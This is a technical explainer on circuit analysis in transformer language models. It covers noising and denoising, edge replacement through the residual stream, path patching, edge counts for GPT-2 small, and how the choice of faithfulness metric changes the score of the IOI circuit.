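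This happens in the toy network when A is restored in the corrupted run. The output is 3, with A contributing 2 and B contributing 1. B is outside the proposed circuit and would add 0 on the corrupted input if A were not restored. It adds 1 only because it reads A's restored output. If the researcher instead runs the clean input and replaces B's output with its value from the corrupted run, B adds 0 whatever it reads, so no clean information passes through it.

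If the circuit includes the embedded input and the researcher restores that too, clean information leaks to every component. Each component then recomputes its clean output, so the toy network outputs 7 no matter what else is in the circuit. A smaller leak occurs in GPT-2 small if a researcher restores induction head 5.5, because every later head and MLP block can receive its clean output, including those outside the proposed circuit.

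Information can also leak in from earlier components, because a restored value reflects the clean computation that produced it. Suppose the proposed circuit is B alone. Restoring B in the corrupted run adds 3 to the output, but B computed that value from a total input of 4, half of which came from A. If the researcher instead runs the clean input with A ablated, B reads 2 and adds only 1, so the restoration test attributes to B an effect that depends on A.

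Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are necessary. But restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", which can make this one late component look like the whole circuit, because the neuron's saved value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel".

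Corrupting the complement in a clean run avoids both leaks if the complement includes everything outside the circuit. But when researchers replace whole components, the components they keep can still affect one another through every connection between them, including those the proposed circuit omits. Miller and colleagues note this mismatch in the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues specified by its edges but evaluated by replacing nodes.

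Miller and colleagues also classified seven earlier studies by design. Four corrupted the complement and three restored the circuit, and no two used exactly the same method. A high score from restoration is weaker evidence that a circuit is complete, since components outside the circuit may have helped produce the result.

### What each direction detects and misses

Noising and denoising can also lead to different conclusions about whether a component matters at all. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical set of three components in a larger network, where P and Q feed into R, and only R connects to the output. In an AND arrangement, R works only if both P and Q supply the right signal. In an OR arrangement, either one is enough.

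| Arrangement | Noising P or Q alone | Noising R | Denoising P or Q alone | Denoising R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R needs P AND Q | Breaks the behaviour | Breaks it | Has no effect | Restores it |
| R needs P OR Q | Has no effect | Breaks it | Restores the behaviour | Restores it |

Restoring P alone does nothing in the AND case because Q is still corrupted, and corrupting P alone does nothing in the OR case because Q still supplies a clean signal. Noising one component at a time therefore finds every part of an AND arrangement but misses P and Q in an OR arrangement, and denoising does the reverse.

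Patching P and Q together would reveal them in either case, but the researcher would first have to know which components to pair. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads, not counting larger groups.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND arrangements occur in real transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR arrangements when several heads can do the same job. The IOI measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues broadly fit this description. They patched each head separately in both directions, with ABC prompts as the corrupted inputs. A positive effect in the table means that the head's clean output raises the logit difference:

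| Head | Group | Effect by noising | Effect by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.47 | 1.09 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 | −0.02 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | −1.61 |

The name movers look like parts of an OR arrangement. Restoring head 9.9 alone recovers a large logit difference, and removing it does little damage. Heads 5.5, 3.0 and 4.11 look like parts of an AND arrangement, since the model depends on them but restoring any one of them recovers almost none of the logit difference.

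The choice of direction can greatly change a head's apparent importance. Head 9.6 ranks second of 144 by denoising and 142nd by noising, while head 8.6 ranks 133rd by denoising and first by noising. Both heads belong to the published circuit, but a researcher who used only one direction and kept the highest-ranked heads would miss one of them.

These results also depend on the corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda did detect heads 5.5 and 8.6 by denoising, but their corrupted prompt kept "Mary" in the opening clause. The ABC prompt omits "Mary", which probably explains why restoring these heads has no useful effect there. Across all heads in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation between the two directions of 0.919 with swapped names, but only 0.509 with ABC prompts.

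A gap between the effects of noising and denoising also doesn't show which other component is involved. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that backup head 10.2 behaves as the OR case predicts. Noising it alone lowers the logit difference by 0.05, but its effect rises to 0.31 when the name movers are also noised. Three other backup heads (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working, even though denoising each head has a larger effect than noising it.

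Backup heads usually only partly compensate, so noising can still reveal the component they replace. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. The remaining 30% may be large enough to detect if the original component had a strong effect.

### Using both directions together

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify edges by whether noising, denoising or both detect them. They search for one circuit by noising and another of about the same size by denoising. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. An ADDER edge's effect is separate from the others and adds to them, so both noising and denoising should detect it.

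To check these labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges of the same type leading into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The OR result follows partly from the method, because the noising search tends to leave out edges whose individual removal has little effect. The AND result is more informative, because the labels do not directly guarantee that removing a second edge will add little damage.

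Chen and colleagues also compared the labelled edges with the head groups that Wang and colleagues identified. AND edges into the same component usually came from heads with different functions, while OR edges came almost entirely from heads with the same function. This supports the idea that OR arrangements contain interchangeable heads.

The three labels are a simplification. Both directions detect A in the toy network, so it would count as an ADDER, but its effects differ (4 and 3), so its contribution does not simply add to the rest. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that circuits built from both directions reproduce the model's output no better than circuits found by noising alone. The benefit is completeness. Removing a circuit found with both directions damages the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, which suggests that fewer alternative routes remain.

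## Replacing a single edge through the sum in the residual stream

Replacing a component's output changes what every later component receives from it. Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, contributes to the query, key and value of each of the 36 heads in layers 9 to 11, to four MLP blocks and to the final sum, which makes 113 edges. The claim about this head is only that it steers the name movers, such as head 9.9, by changing their queries. To test that claim for 9.9, a researcher has to change what 8.6 contributes to its query and leave the other 112 edges alone.

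### Changing what one component reads

Head 9.9 reads only the running total in the residual stream, but because that total is a sum, it is easy to work out what 9.9 would have read if one term had a different value. For a sender $X$ and a receiver $Y$, the altered input is

$$\text{in}_Y = s_Y - X_{\text{now}} + X(\tilde{x}),$$

where $s_Y$ is the total that $Y$ would otherwise read, $X_{\text{now}}$ is what $X$ added to it in the current pass, and $X(\tilde{x})$ is the output that $X$ gave on the corrupted input. Only $Y$ reads the altered total. The stream itself carries on unchanged, so, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out, the other components can still receive clean output from $X$ in the same pass.

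In the toy network from the previous section, component A copies the number in the stream, and B adds $\max(0, \text{total} - 1)$. The clean input is 2, and every saved corrupted output is 0. A has two outgoing edges, one to B and one to the output:

| Edges cut | A adds | B reads | B adds | Final sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 + 3 | 7 |
| A to B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 + 2 + 1 | 5 |
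| A to output | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 0 + 3 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 + 0 + 1 | 3 |

Cutting both edges gives 3, the same as replacing A as a whole, and each single cut isolates half of that effect.

The effects of cutting single edges don't always add up to the effect of cutting them together. B also reads the input directly, and cutting the edge from the input to B lowers the output to 5 as well. If the researcher cuts both of B's incoming edges, B reads 0 and adds 0, so the output is 4. Each cut alone lowers the output by 2, but the two together lower it by 3 rather than 4, because B adds nothing once its total falls below 1.

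Replacing edges can also remove the clean input completely. Replacing both A and B left the output at 2 because the input still contributed to the output directly. This contribution is an edge too, and replacing it along with the others brings the output to 0.

### The general rule and a common mistake

To run a whole circuit, the researcher applies the same replacement at every receiver. As Shi and colleagues set out, every edge outside the circuit carries the sender's saved corrupted output. For a circuit $C$, component $v$ therefore reads

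$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u:\,(u,v)\in C} a_u \;+\; \sum_{u:\,(u,v)\notin C} \tilde{a}_u .$$

Here $a_u$ is the output that sender $u$ has just computed in the current pass, and $\tilde{a}_u$ is its saved corrupted output. In pseudocode:

```
def read(v):                          # v is one input of one component
    return sum(saved[u] if (u, v) in cut else current[u]
               for u in senders(v))

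current = {"input": embed(clean)}
for c in components:                  # in the order the model runs them
    if is_head(c):
        current[c] = c(read((c, "q")), read((c, "k")), read((c, "v")))
    else:
        current[c] = c(read(c))
result = unembed(read("output"))
```

A researcher can easily use the wrong value for $a_u$. Suppose they cut two edges in the toy network, from the input to A and from A to B. A now reads 0 and adds 0, so the stream that reaches B holds 2, all from the input. Subtracting A's current output of 0 and adding its saved corrupted output of 0 leaves B reading 2. B then adds 1, and the network outputs 2 + 0 + 1 = 3.

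Subtracting the 2 that A output in a saved clean run would instead give the wrong result, because the stream no longer contains that 2. B would read 0 and add 0, and the output would be 2.

The mistake has no effect when only one edge is cut, because nothing upstream has changed and the sender's current output is still its clean output. Tests on single edges won't reveal it. A better check is to cut every edge, which should reproduce the corrupted output exactly. In the toy network, the correct method gives 0, but the faulty one gives −5 because it subtracts the clean outputs 2, 2 and 3 from a final stream that holds only 2.

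Published formulas don't always make clear whether a kept edge carries the sender's current value or one saved from the clean run. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), which applies edge replacement to image models, writes the term for a kept edge as $r_u(x)$, the sender's contribution on the clean input. If this were a saved value, every kept edge into the final sum would carry a clean value, and cuts further upstream would have no effect. The toy network with the two cuts above would output 7. The notation is probably shorthand for the current value, because the paper adapts the pruning procedure introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023).

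### Layer normalisation

Each head and MLP block in GPT-2 applies layer normalisation to the sum before using it. This subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a scale and shift learned in training. The edge formula still gives the right sum, because normalisation happens afterwards. But the divisor depends on the whole sum, so changing one term rescales all the others.

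Suppose a receiver gets (3, 0) from component P and (0, 4) from component Q and, for simplicity, that normalisation only divides the sum by its length. The sum (3, 4) has length 5, so the normalised input is (0.6, 0.8). If the researcher replaces Q's contribution with a saved value of (0, 0), the sum becomes (3, 0) and the normalised input becomes (1, 0). P's contribution has grown from 0.6 to 1, although the researcher did not change P's edge. If the saved value is (0, −4) instead, the length is still 5 and P's contribution stays at 0.6.

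The measured effect of an edge therefore includes any change that replacing it causes in the scale of the other contributions. Values from a corrupted prompt should usually change that scale less than zeros do, because they are about as large as the values they replace. A researcher can also isolate the edge's own contribution by holding the divisor at its clean value, but the receiver then computes something the model would not compute from that total.

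The method depends more on where a model applies normalisation than on how. GPT-2 normalises the input to each component and leaves the stream unchanged. The original 2017 transformer and the language model BERT instead normalise the stream after each addition. Every later normalisation rescales an early component's output, so subtracting the original output at a late layer would give the wrong total. When a reader of *How To Do Patching Fast*, the post that introduced the edge-replacement library AutoCircuit, asked whether the method still works with layer normalisation between the layers, its author replied that it does not, but knew of no models built that way.

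### Queries, keys and values

A head's query, key and value normally come from the same stream, but a researcher can supply a different total for each. The weight that a head places on position $j$ from position $i$ is

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q\, n_i^{Q})\cdot(W_K\, n_j^{K})}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

and the vector it carries from $j$ is $W_V\, n_j^{V}$. Here $n^Q$, $n^K$ and $n^V$ are the three totals after normalisation, and $d$ is the length of a query vector. In an ordinary run, the three are equal at each position.

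Cutting the edge from 8.6 to the query of 9.9 can therefore change which words 9.9 attends to, but not what it would copy from each of them. Cutting an edge into the value does the opposite. In the IOI circuit, researchers can use this to distinguish a failure to find "Mary" from a failure to copy the name after finding it.

Most of the edges in the graph come from treating each head's three inputs separately. In layer $l$ of GPT-2 small, counting from zero, each of the 12 heads can receive from the embedded input and from the 13 components in each earlier layer, which makes $1 + 13l$ senders. The MLP block in the same layer can receive from those senders and from the layer's 12 heads.

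| Receiver | Senders in layer $l$ | Inputs of this kind | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | $1 + 13l$ | 36 per layer | 31,320 |
| MLP blocks | $13 + 13l$ | 1 per layer | 1,014 |
| Final output | 157 | 1 | 157 |
| Total | | | 32,491 |

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses this graph and gives a rounded figure of 32,000 edges. Conmy and colleagues report 32,923, which is 432 more than the formula gives, or three for each of the 144 heads. The extra edges are presumably the links from a head's own query, key and value to its output. Miller and colleagues say that AutoCircuit leaves out certain edges that Conmy and colleagues count, including some labelled "Direct Computation", and that the underlying graphs are equivalent. For a smaller model with two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks, the formula gives 257 edges and Conmy and colleagues report 305, again three more per head.

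A published circuit can look much larger when written as edges. Conmy and colleagues translated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit into this graph by connecting every head in one group to every head in the groups it feeds, through either the query or the key and value. They also added the MLP blocks and all their connections to these heads, the input and the output. The result has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the total. Many of them come from connecting whole groups, and nobody had tested each one separately.

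Researchers sometimes merge inputs to make the graph smaller. For their main IOI example, Conmy and colleagues did not separate queries, keys and values. Żukowska and colleagues went further and gave all the heads in a layer one shared input, but kept their outputs separate. They estimated that this divides the number of edges by roughly the number of heads. In GPT-2 small, it would reduce the number of edges into heads from 31,320 to 870 and the total number of edges to 2,041.

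With a shared input, the model still computes the same function, as Żukowska and colleagues say, but the possible interventions are coarser. A researcher who cuts the edge from head 8.6 into layer 9 changes the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads there. If the output changes, the researcher cannot tell from this experiment whether the cause was the query of one name mover or the value of another head.

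Researchers can also divide edges by token position, which matters when a head does different things at different positions. Heimersheim and Janiak studied how a small model completes the documentation of Python functions and found that head 1.4 has two roles at different positions. Conmy and colleagues kept all positions together when they analysed the same model, because the prompts were long and separating positions would have made the experiments much slower. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the two roles from their result. Separating the 14 token positions of the John-and-Mary sentence would raise the number of edges in GPT-2 small to about 455,000.

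### Other transformer designs

Which edges exist depends on the order in which a model runs its components. In GPT-2, an MLP block reads the stream after the heads in its own layer have added their outputs. In the Pythia models, which include the one with the sports-recall circuit that Miller and colleagues tested, the heads and the MLP block of a layer both read the stream at the start of the layer, so no edge runs from a head to the MLP block in the same layer. A model with this parallel design and the dimensions of GPT-2 small would have 32,347 edges, 144 fewer than GPT-2 small.

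Code written for GPT-2 can go wrong here. If it gives an MLP block a corrupted contribution from a head in the same layer, it subtracts a term that the block's input never contained. The check that cuts every edge would usually reveal this error too.

Google's Gemma 2 models normalise each block's input, as GPT-2 does, but they also normalise each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The stream is still a sum of these normalised outputs, so the edge formula works for whole attention blocks and MLP blocks. Within an attention block, however, the model adds the heads' outputs together before normalising, so the size of one head's contribution depends on the other heads.

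Using the numbers from the earlier example, suppose heads P and Q are in the same attention block and have raw outputs (3, 0) and (0, 4). The block then adds (0.6, 0.8) to the stream. Replacing Q's raw output with zeros makes the block add (1, 0), which also changes P's contribution.

One solution is to divide each head's raw output by the divisor from the same run and treat the result as that head's output. In the clean run, P then contributes (0.6, 0) and Q contributes (0, 0.8). The saved corrupted outputs use the corrupted run's divisor. This restores the sum and lets the researcher cut edges from one head without changing the other heads' contributions. But the total of clean and corrupted contributions may be one that the normalisation could never have produced. Treating the attention block as a single node avoids this problem but loses the distinction between heads.

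### Edges and paths

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by path patching, and many people use this term for edge replacement too. Their procedure is slightly different. To test how head $h$ affects a later receiver $r$, they save the activations from a clean and a corrupted run and then do the following:

1. Run the model on the clean input with the output of $h$ set to its corrupted value and every other head held at its clean output. Let the MLP blocks recompute, and record what $r$ receives.
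2. Run the model on the clean input again, give $r$ the recorded input, and let everything after $r$ respond normally.

In the first of these runs, the change in $h$ reaches $r$ both directly and through any MLP blocks between them. Edge replacement changes only the direct contribution. Suppose A in the toy network is a head and B is an MLP block. Path patching from A to the output lets B respond to the change and gives 3, while cutting the edge from A to the output gives 5.

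Subtracting one value and adding another does not work as a shortcut for this kind of path patching. *How To Do Patching Fast* explains that edge replacement is quick because the receiver's input changes by the same amount as the sender's output. In the path-patching example, A's output falls by 2 but the final sum falls by 4, and the only way to find the change in the sum is to run B.

Miller and colleagues nevertheless describe the method of Wang and colleagues as equivalent to resample ablation of edges. This is true if the graph has only heads as nodes and the MLP blocks count as part of the connections between them. Wang and colleagues drew the graph this way because IOI mainly requires moving names between positions. But with this graph, a large effect of one head on another may depend on an MLP block that the circuit diagram does not show.

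*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) extended the idea to any set of paths from the input to the output. To define such an intervention, the researcher imagines the model split into its separate paths, each with its own copy of every component it passes through, so that different copies can receive different inputs. Miller and colleagues call this the "treeified" view, and Redwood Research's causal scrubbing also uses it.

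The toy network has four paths: from the input straight to the output, through A, through B, and through A and then B. Each further component in sequence doubles the number. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of the 36 head inputs or skip the heads, and then go through the MLP block or skip it. This gives $(37 \times 2)^{12}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ paths, compared with 32,491 edges. Miller and colleagues say this exponential growth often makes tests on the split model impractical, and they leave such tests out of their experiments.

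Some interventions on paths need only edge replacement. In the toy network, corrupting the path through A and then B is the same as cutting the edge from A to B, and both give 5. With more components, the researcher may also have to stop the change from spreading outside the path. *How To Do Patching Fast* gives the example of a path running from the input through head 0.0, an MLP block and head 1.0 to the output. Corrupting what the MLP block receives from head 0.0 changes the block's output, which also reaches head 1.1. The researcher can keep the change from reaching head 1.1 by running the model on the corrupted input and supplying saved clean values along every edge not on the path.

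This works as long as no component has to produce two different results that both travel onwards. The post gives a case where one does:

- Input → head 0.0 → MLP → head 1.0 → output
- Input → head 0.1 → MLP → head 1.1 → output

Corrupting exactly these two paths requires giving head 1.0 the MLP output computed from a corrupted 0.0 and a clean 0.1, and giving head 1.1 the output computed from a clean 0.0 and a corrupted 0.1. But a single pass computes only one output for the MLP block. Corrupting every edge on the two paths would also corrupt the path from 0.0 through the MLP block to 1.1, which is not one of the two.

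A set of edges is therefore a weaker hypothesis about a circuit than a set of paths. If the set includes an edge into a component and an edge out of it, information can pass from the first edge to the second, whether or not the researcher believes that it does. This is acceptable for most circuits because edge replacement can test the whole set in one pass.

### Edge replacement in software

The code Conmy and colleagues published for their search method, ACDC, relies on the TransformerLens library. The library provides named points in a model where a user's function, called a hook, can read or change the activations. The code's documentation, under the name *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describes the result as a completely editable computational graph.

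The main parts are visible in *edge attribution patching*, a separate code base that calls the ACDC software. It sets up hooks on the senders and receivers, along with two stores of activations. The "corrupted" store holds the saved outputs, and the "online" store holds the components' outputs from the current pass. Keeping the online store up to date avoids mistakenly subtracting an old clean value.

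AutoCircuit, which Miller and colleagues released with their paper, arranges the same computation differently. It stacks the saved outputs of all the senders into one large array and the current outputs into another of the same shape. Each receiver has a list of numbers called a mask, with one entry $m_{uv}$ for every sender. The entry is 1 if the edge is cut and 0 if it is kept, and the receiver reads

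$$\text{in}_v = s_v + \sum_u m_{uv}\,(\tilde{a}_u - a_u),$$

where $s_v$ is the ordinary stream. This is the edge formula in another form. The advantage is practical, because a graphics processor can subtract one whole array from the other, multiply by the mask and add up the result without handling each edge in turn. *How To Do Patching Fast* credits the approach to work by Li, Davies and Nadeau from 2023. (The masks can also take values between 0 and 1, which some search methods use.)

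A researcher using the *AutoCircuit* library lists the edges to cut by name. In the library's examples, "A2.4->Resid End" is the edge from head 2.4 to the final residual stream, and a suffix such as ".Q" on a receiving head selects its query input.

Miller and colleagues timed AutoCircuit and the original code on the ACDC search, using a two-layer model with half a million parameters. AutoCircuit was much faster, and its running time stayed the same however many edges the circuit contained, while the original code's running time depended heavily on the number of edges. They warn that this is not a fair test of edge replacement alone, because AutoCircuit also avoids recomputing early layers when the cuts are all in later ones. The comparison on GPT-2 is incomplete because the original code became too slow to test conveniently with more than half of the edges included.

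This method is faster but uses more memory. Each of the two arrays stores one residual-stream vector per sender for every token of every prompt in the batch. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 768-dimensional vectors, so one array needs 120,576 numbers per token. At four bytes per number, the two arrays together take just under 1 MB per token, or about 1.35 GB for 100 prompts of 14 tokens.

Much of this is redundant, because a head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers and then multiplies them by a fixed matrix to get the 768 that it adds to the stream. Storing the 64 numbers and repeating the multiplication when needed would reduce each array to 19,200 numbers per token, but would take extra computation. The simplest way to save memory is to use smaller batches.

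Both problems are worse in larger models. The number of edges grows faster than model size because it rises roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but about 69 times as many edges (2,235,025 by the same counting rules). The two arrays would take 16 MB per token.

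## Scoring how faithfully an isolated circuit reproduces the model

To judge a circuit, a researcher runs the model with everything outside the circuit corrupted, compares the resulting logits with the full model's, and reduces the comparison to a single number. The choice of score can change which of two circuits looks better, and sometimes whether a circuit appears to work at all.

### Logit difference recovered

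On a clean input $x$, let $d_M(x)$ be the full model's logit difference and $d_C(x)$ the difference when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. The plain score is the percentage of the model's average difference that the circuit reproduces:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M(x)]}\times 100\%.$$

Wang and colleagues scored the IOI circuit this way. Its average difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which gives 87%.

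A score of 0% means that the output favours neither name. An empty circuit may score more or less than that, because the corrupted prompt can favour one of the names by itself. Some studies therefore subtract a baseline $d_0(x)$, which is the same logit difference with everything corrupted:

$$\text{normalised} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C(x)]-\mathbb{E}[d_0(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M(x)]-\mathbb{E}[d_0(x)]}\times 100\%.$$

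Suppose the average difference is 4.0 for the model, 0.5 for the model with everything corrupted, and 3.3 for the circuit. The plain score is 3.3 / 4.0 = 82.5%, and the normalised score is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 80%. An empty circuit would get 12.5% on the plain score and 0% on the normalised one.

The correction is small here, but it is large when the names are swapped, because the corrupted prompt's answer is then "John" and the baseline is about −4.0. A circuit with a difference of 3.3 then gets a normalised score of 91%, and one with a difference of 0, which favours neither name, gets 50%. Normalised scores are therefore comparable only between experiments that corrupt the prompt in the same way.

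Researchers also have to agree on what "everything corrupted" includes. In the toy network, where the output is the logit difference and A is the proposed circuit, replacing B lowers the output from the full model's 7 to 4. If the baseline run corrupts the input as well as A and B, it outputs 0 and the circuit scores 57%. If the baseline leaves the input clean, it outputs 2 and the circuit scores (4 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 40%.

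### Scores above 100%

Both scores can exceed 100%. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which presents a way to train a model so that fewer edges carry a behaviour, reports normalised scores from 53% to 125%, with a median of 95%. A circuit at 125% is no better than one at 75%, since both differ from the model's preference by the same amount, in opposite directions.

Scores above 100% often come from leaving out components that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name movers. Suppose a model's helpful heads add 8 to the logit difference and its negative heads subtract 4, leaving 4. A circuit with all the helpful heads and none of the negative ones has a difference of 8 and scores 200%. One with only half of the helpful contribution and no negative heads has a difference of 4 and scores 100%, although it misses most of what the model does. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved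 problem.

Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute difference between the two averages, so an overshoot of 0.46 counts the same as a shortfall of 0.46. This measure penalizes the circuit at 200%, but the one at 100% still gets a perfect score.

### KL divergence

Conmy and colleagues proposed KL divergence partly to deal with negative components, because it penalises deviations in both directions. It compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

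$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_M \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_t P_M(t)\,\log\frac{P_M(t)}{P_C(t)},$$

where $P_M(t)$ is the probability that the full model gives token $t$ and $P_C(t)$ is the probability with only the circuit clean. Researchers average this over prompts. The best value is zero and there is no upper limit.

KL divergence also counts differences that have nothing to do with the task. The invented numbers below compare a model with two circuits, assuming that the other tokens keep their proportions relative to one another:

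| | "Mary" | "John" | All other tokens | Logit difference | Recovered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 3.22 | | |
| Circuit X | 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 3.22 | 100% | 0.66 |
| Circuit Y | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 37% | 0.08 |

The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. Circuit X keeps the model's ratio of 25 to 1, so it scores perfectly on this metric even though it gives the other tokens far too little probability. Circuit Y gives the other tokens the right probabilities but favors one name over the other much less strongly than the model does. Y scores far better on KL divergence, but a researcher who wants to know how the model chooses between the names should prefer X.

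KL divergence also measures how closely a circuit matches the model, whether or not the model is right. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched for circuits that perform a copying task in five Pythia models. In the smallest model, the circuit they used to set up the search had a KL divergence of 0.24, and the circuits they found averaged 42% accuracy. In the largest, these figures were 0.50 and 88%. The smallest model's circuits match their model more closely but are usually wrong, because that model often fails the task.

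### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the correct token $y$ first:

$$\text{Acc}(C) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_t P_C(t \mid x,\tilde{x}) = y\Big],$$

where $D$ is the set of test prompts. It is easy to interpret, but the result depends on which tokens compete. Makou and colleagues compared the correct token with the whole vocabulary, while Miller and colleagues scored the sports-recall circuit on only three tokens, one for each sport.

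Accuracy also doesn't measure how close each decision was. If a circuit lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0.1 on every prompt, its accuracy at choosing between the two names is still 100%, but a further loss of 0.2 would reduce it to 0%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using accuracy to find components, since many usually contribute and the one that happens to change the answer gets all the credit. They consider it reasonable for checking a finished circuit, because getting the right answer is often what matters.

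A circuit's accuracy has to be compared with the full model's. The circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak found for completing Python documentation got only 58% right, but this was slightly better than the full model's 56%.

### Probability compared with logit difference

Another option is the probability of the correct token. Its meaning is clear, but the same change inside the model can affect it very differently depending on its starting value. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 30% to 76%. Components add vectors to the residual stream, so their effects are closer to fixed changes in logits than to fixed changes in probability.

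Zhang and Nanda found that probability can miss components with a negative effect. In their denoising experiments with the second "John" replaced, it missed head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers that the logit difference detects. The corrupted model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, below the 0.027 detection threshold. With ABC prompts, the starting probability was 0.0005, and probability missed both heads while the logit difference still detected them.

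Noising leaves more room for the probability of the correct name to rise, since GPT-2 small starts at about one half on clean IOI prompts. But on a task where the model is almost certain of the answer, removing a negative component could barely raise the probability.

The choice of measure also affected where Zhang and Nanda located fact recall in GPT-2 XL. They restored MLP outputs, five layers at a time, at each token of the prompt's subject. They then divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens:

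| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token matters more when the effect is measured by probability, while the middle tokens matter more when it is measured by logit difference. A claim that the model recalls facts at the last token therefore depends partly on which measure is used.

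Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. They give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names equally, which helps the model output a name but not choose between names. Such a head doesn't change the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but they warn that it doesn't show whether the correct answer improved or the wrong one got worse. They suggest also checking the log probability of each answer, but log probability barely changes once the model is nearly certain.

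Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice of measure to matter less for confirming a circuit than for finding one, because every measure should agree on a correct circuit. This is true of a circuit that reproduces the model almost perfectly. But most published circuits leave a noticeable gap, and the measures can then rank alternatives differently, as with circuits X and Y.

### Averaging over prompts

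A researcher can average the logit differences before dividing, as in the formulas above, or calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1:

| | Model | Circuit | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Ratio of the means | 2.25 | 2 | 89% |
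| Mean of the ratios | | | 137.5% |

The circuit appears to fall slightly short of the model when scored by the ratio of the means, but to overshoot it when scored by the mean of the ratios. On prompt 2, the circuit differs from the model by only 0.5, but dividing by a small number turns this into a large percentage.

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the means. Miller and colleagues consider the mean of the ratios more natural, and they reject the claim that the two are equivalent. In their counterexample, the model's difference is −1 or 1 on each prompt and averages one billionth, and the circuit's difference is always 1. The ratio of the means is then one billion, while the mean of the ratios lies between −1 and 1.

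For IOI, however, the ratio of the means seems safer, because the model's average difference is far from zero, while its difference on individual prompts can be close to zero or negative. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores above 10,000%, and a few of these can dominate an average. The sign can also mislead, since a prompt scores −200% if the model slightly prefers the wrong name (−0.5) and the circuit prefers the right one (+1).

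### Scoring the IOI circuit again

Miller and colleagues tested how much the reported 87% depended on such choices. They kept the circuit the same and changed the way they measured it:

| Choice in the original evaluation | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Replace heads outside the circuit | Replace edges outside the circuit | Rises to nearly 150% on average |
| Average activations over ABC prompts | Resample activations from single ABC prompts | Falls |
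| Use the token positions specified in the circuit | Ablate at every position | Falls |
| Divide the averages | Average the percentages | Rises substantially |
| Average over a few ABC prompts | Average over more | Rises steadily |
| Mix both orders of the opening names | Score each order separately | Higher when the repeated name comes first |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Miller and colleagues argue that if Wang and colleagues had got such results, they would have had much less confidence in the circuit and might have chosen different edges.

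The change from heads to edges is the most damaging, because Wang and colleagues described the circuit by its edges. Replacing only heads left some connections outside the circuit clean, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. Removing these connections raised the score to nearly 150%, so together they must lower the logit difference. The circuit as described therefore differs from the full model by about 50 points, compared with 13 for the larger set of connections that Wang and colleagues tested.

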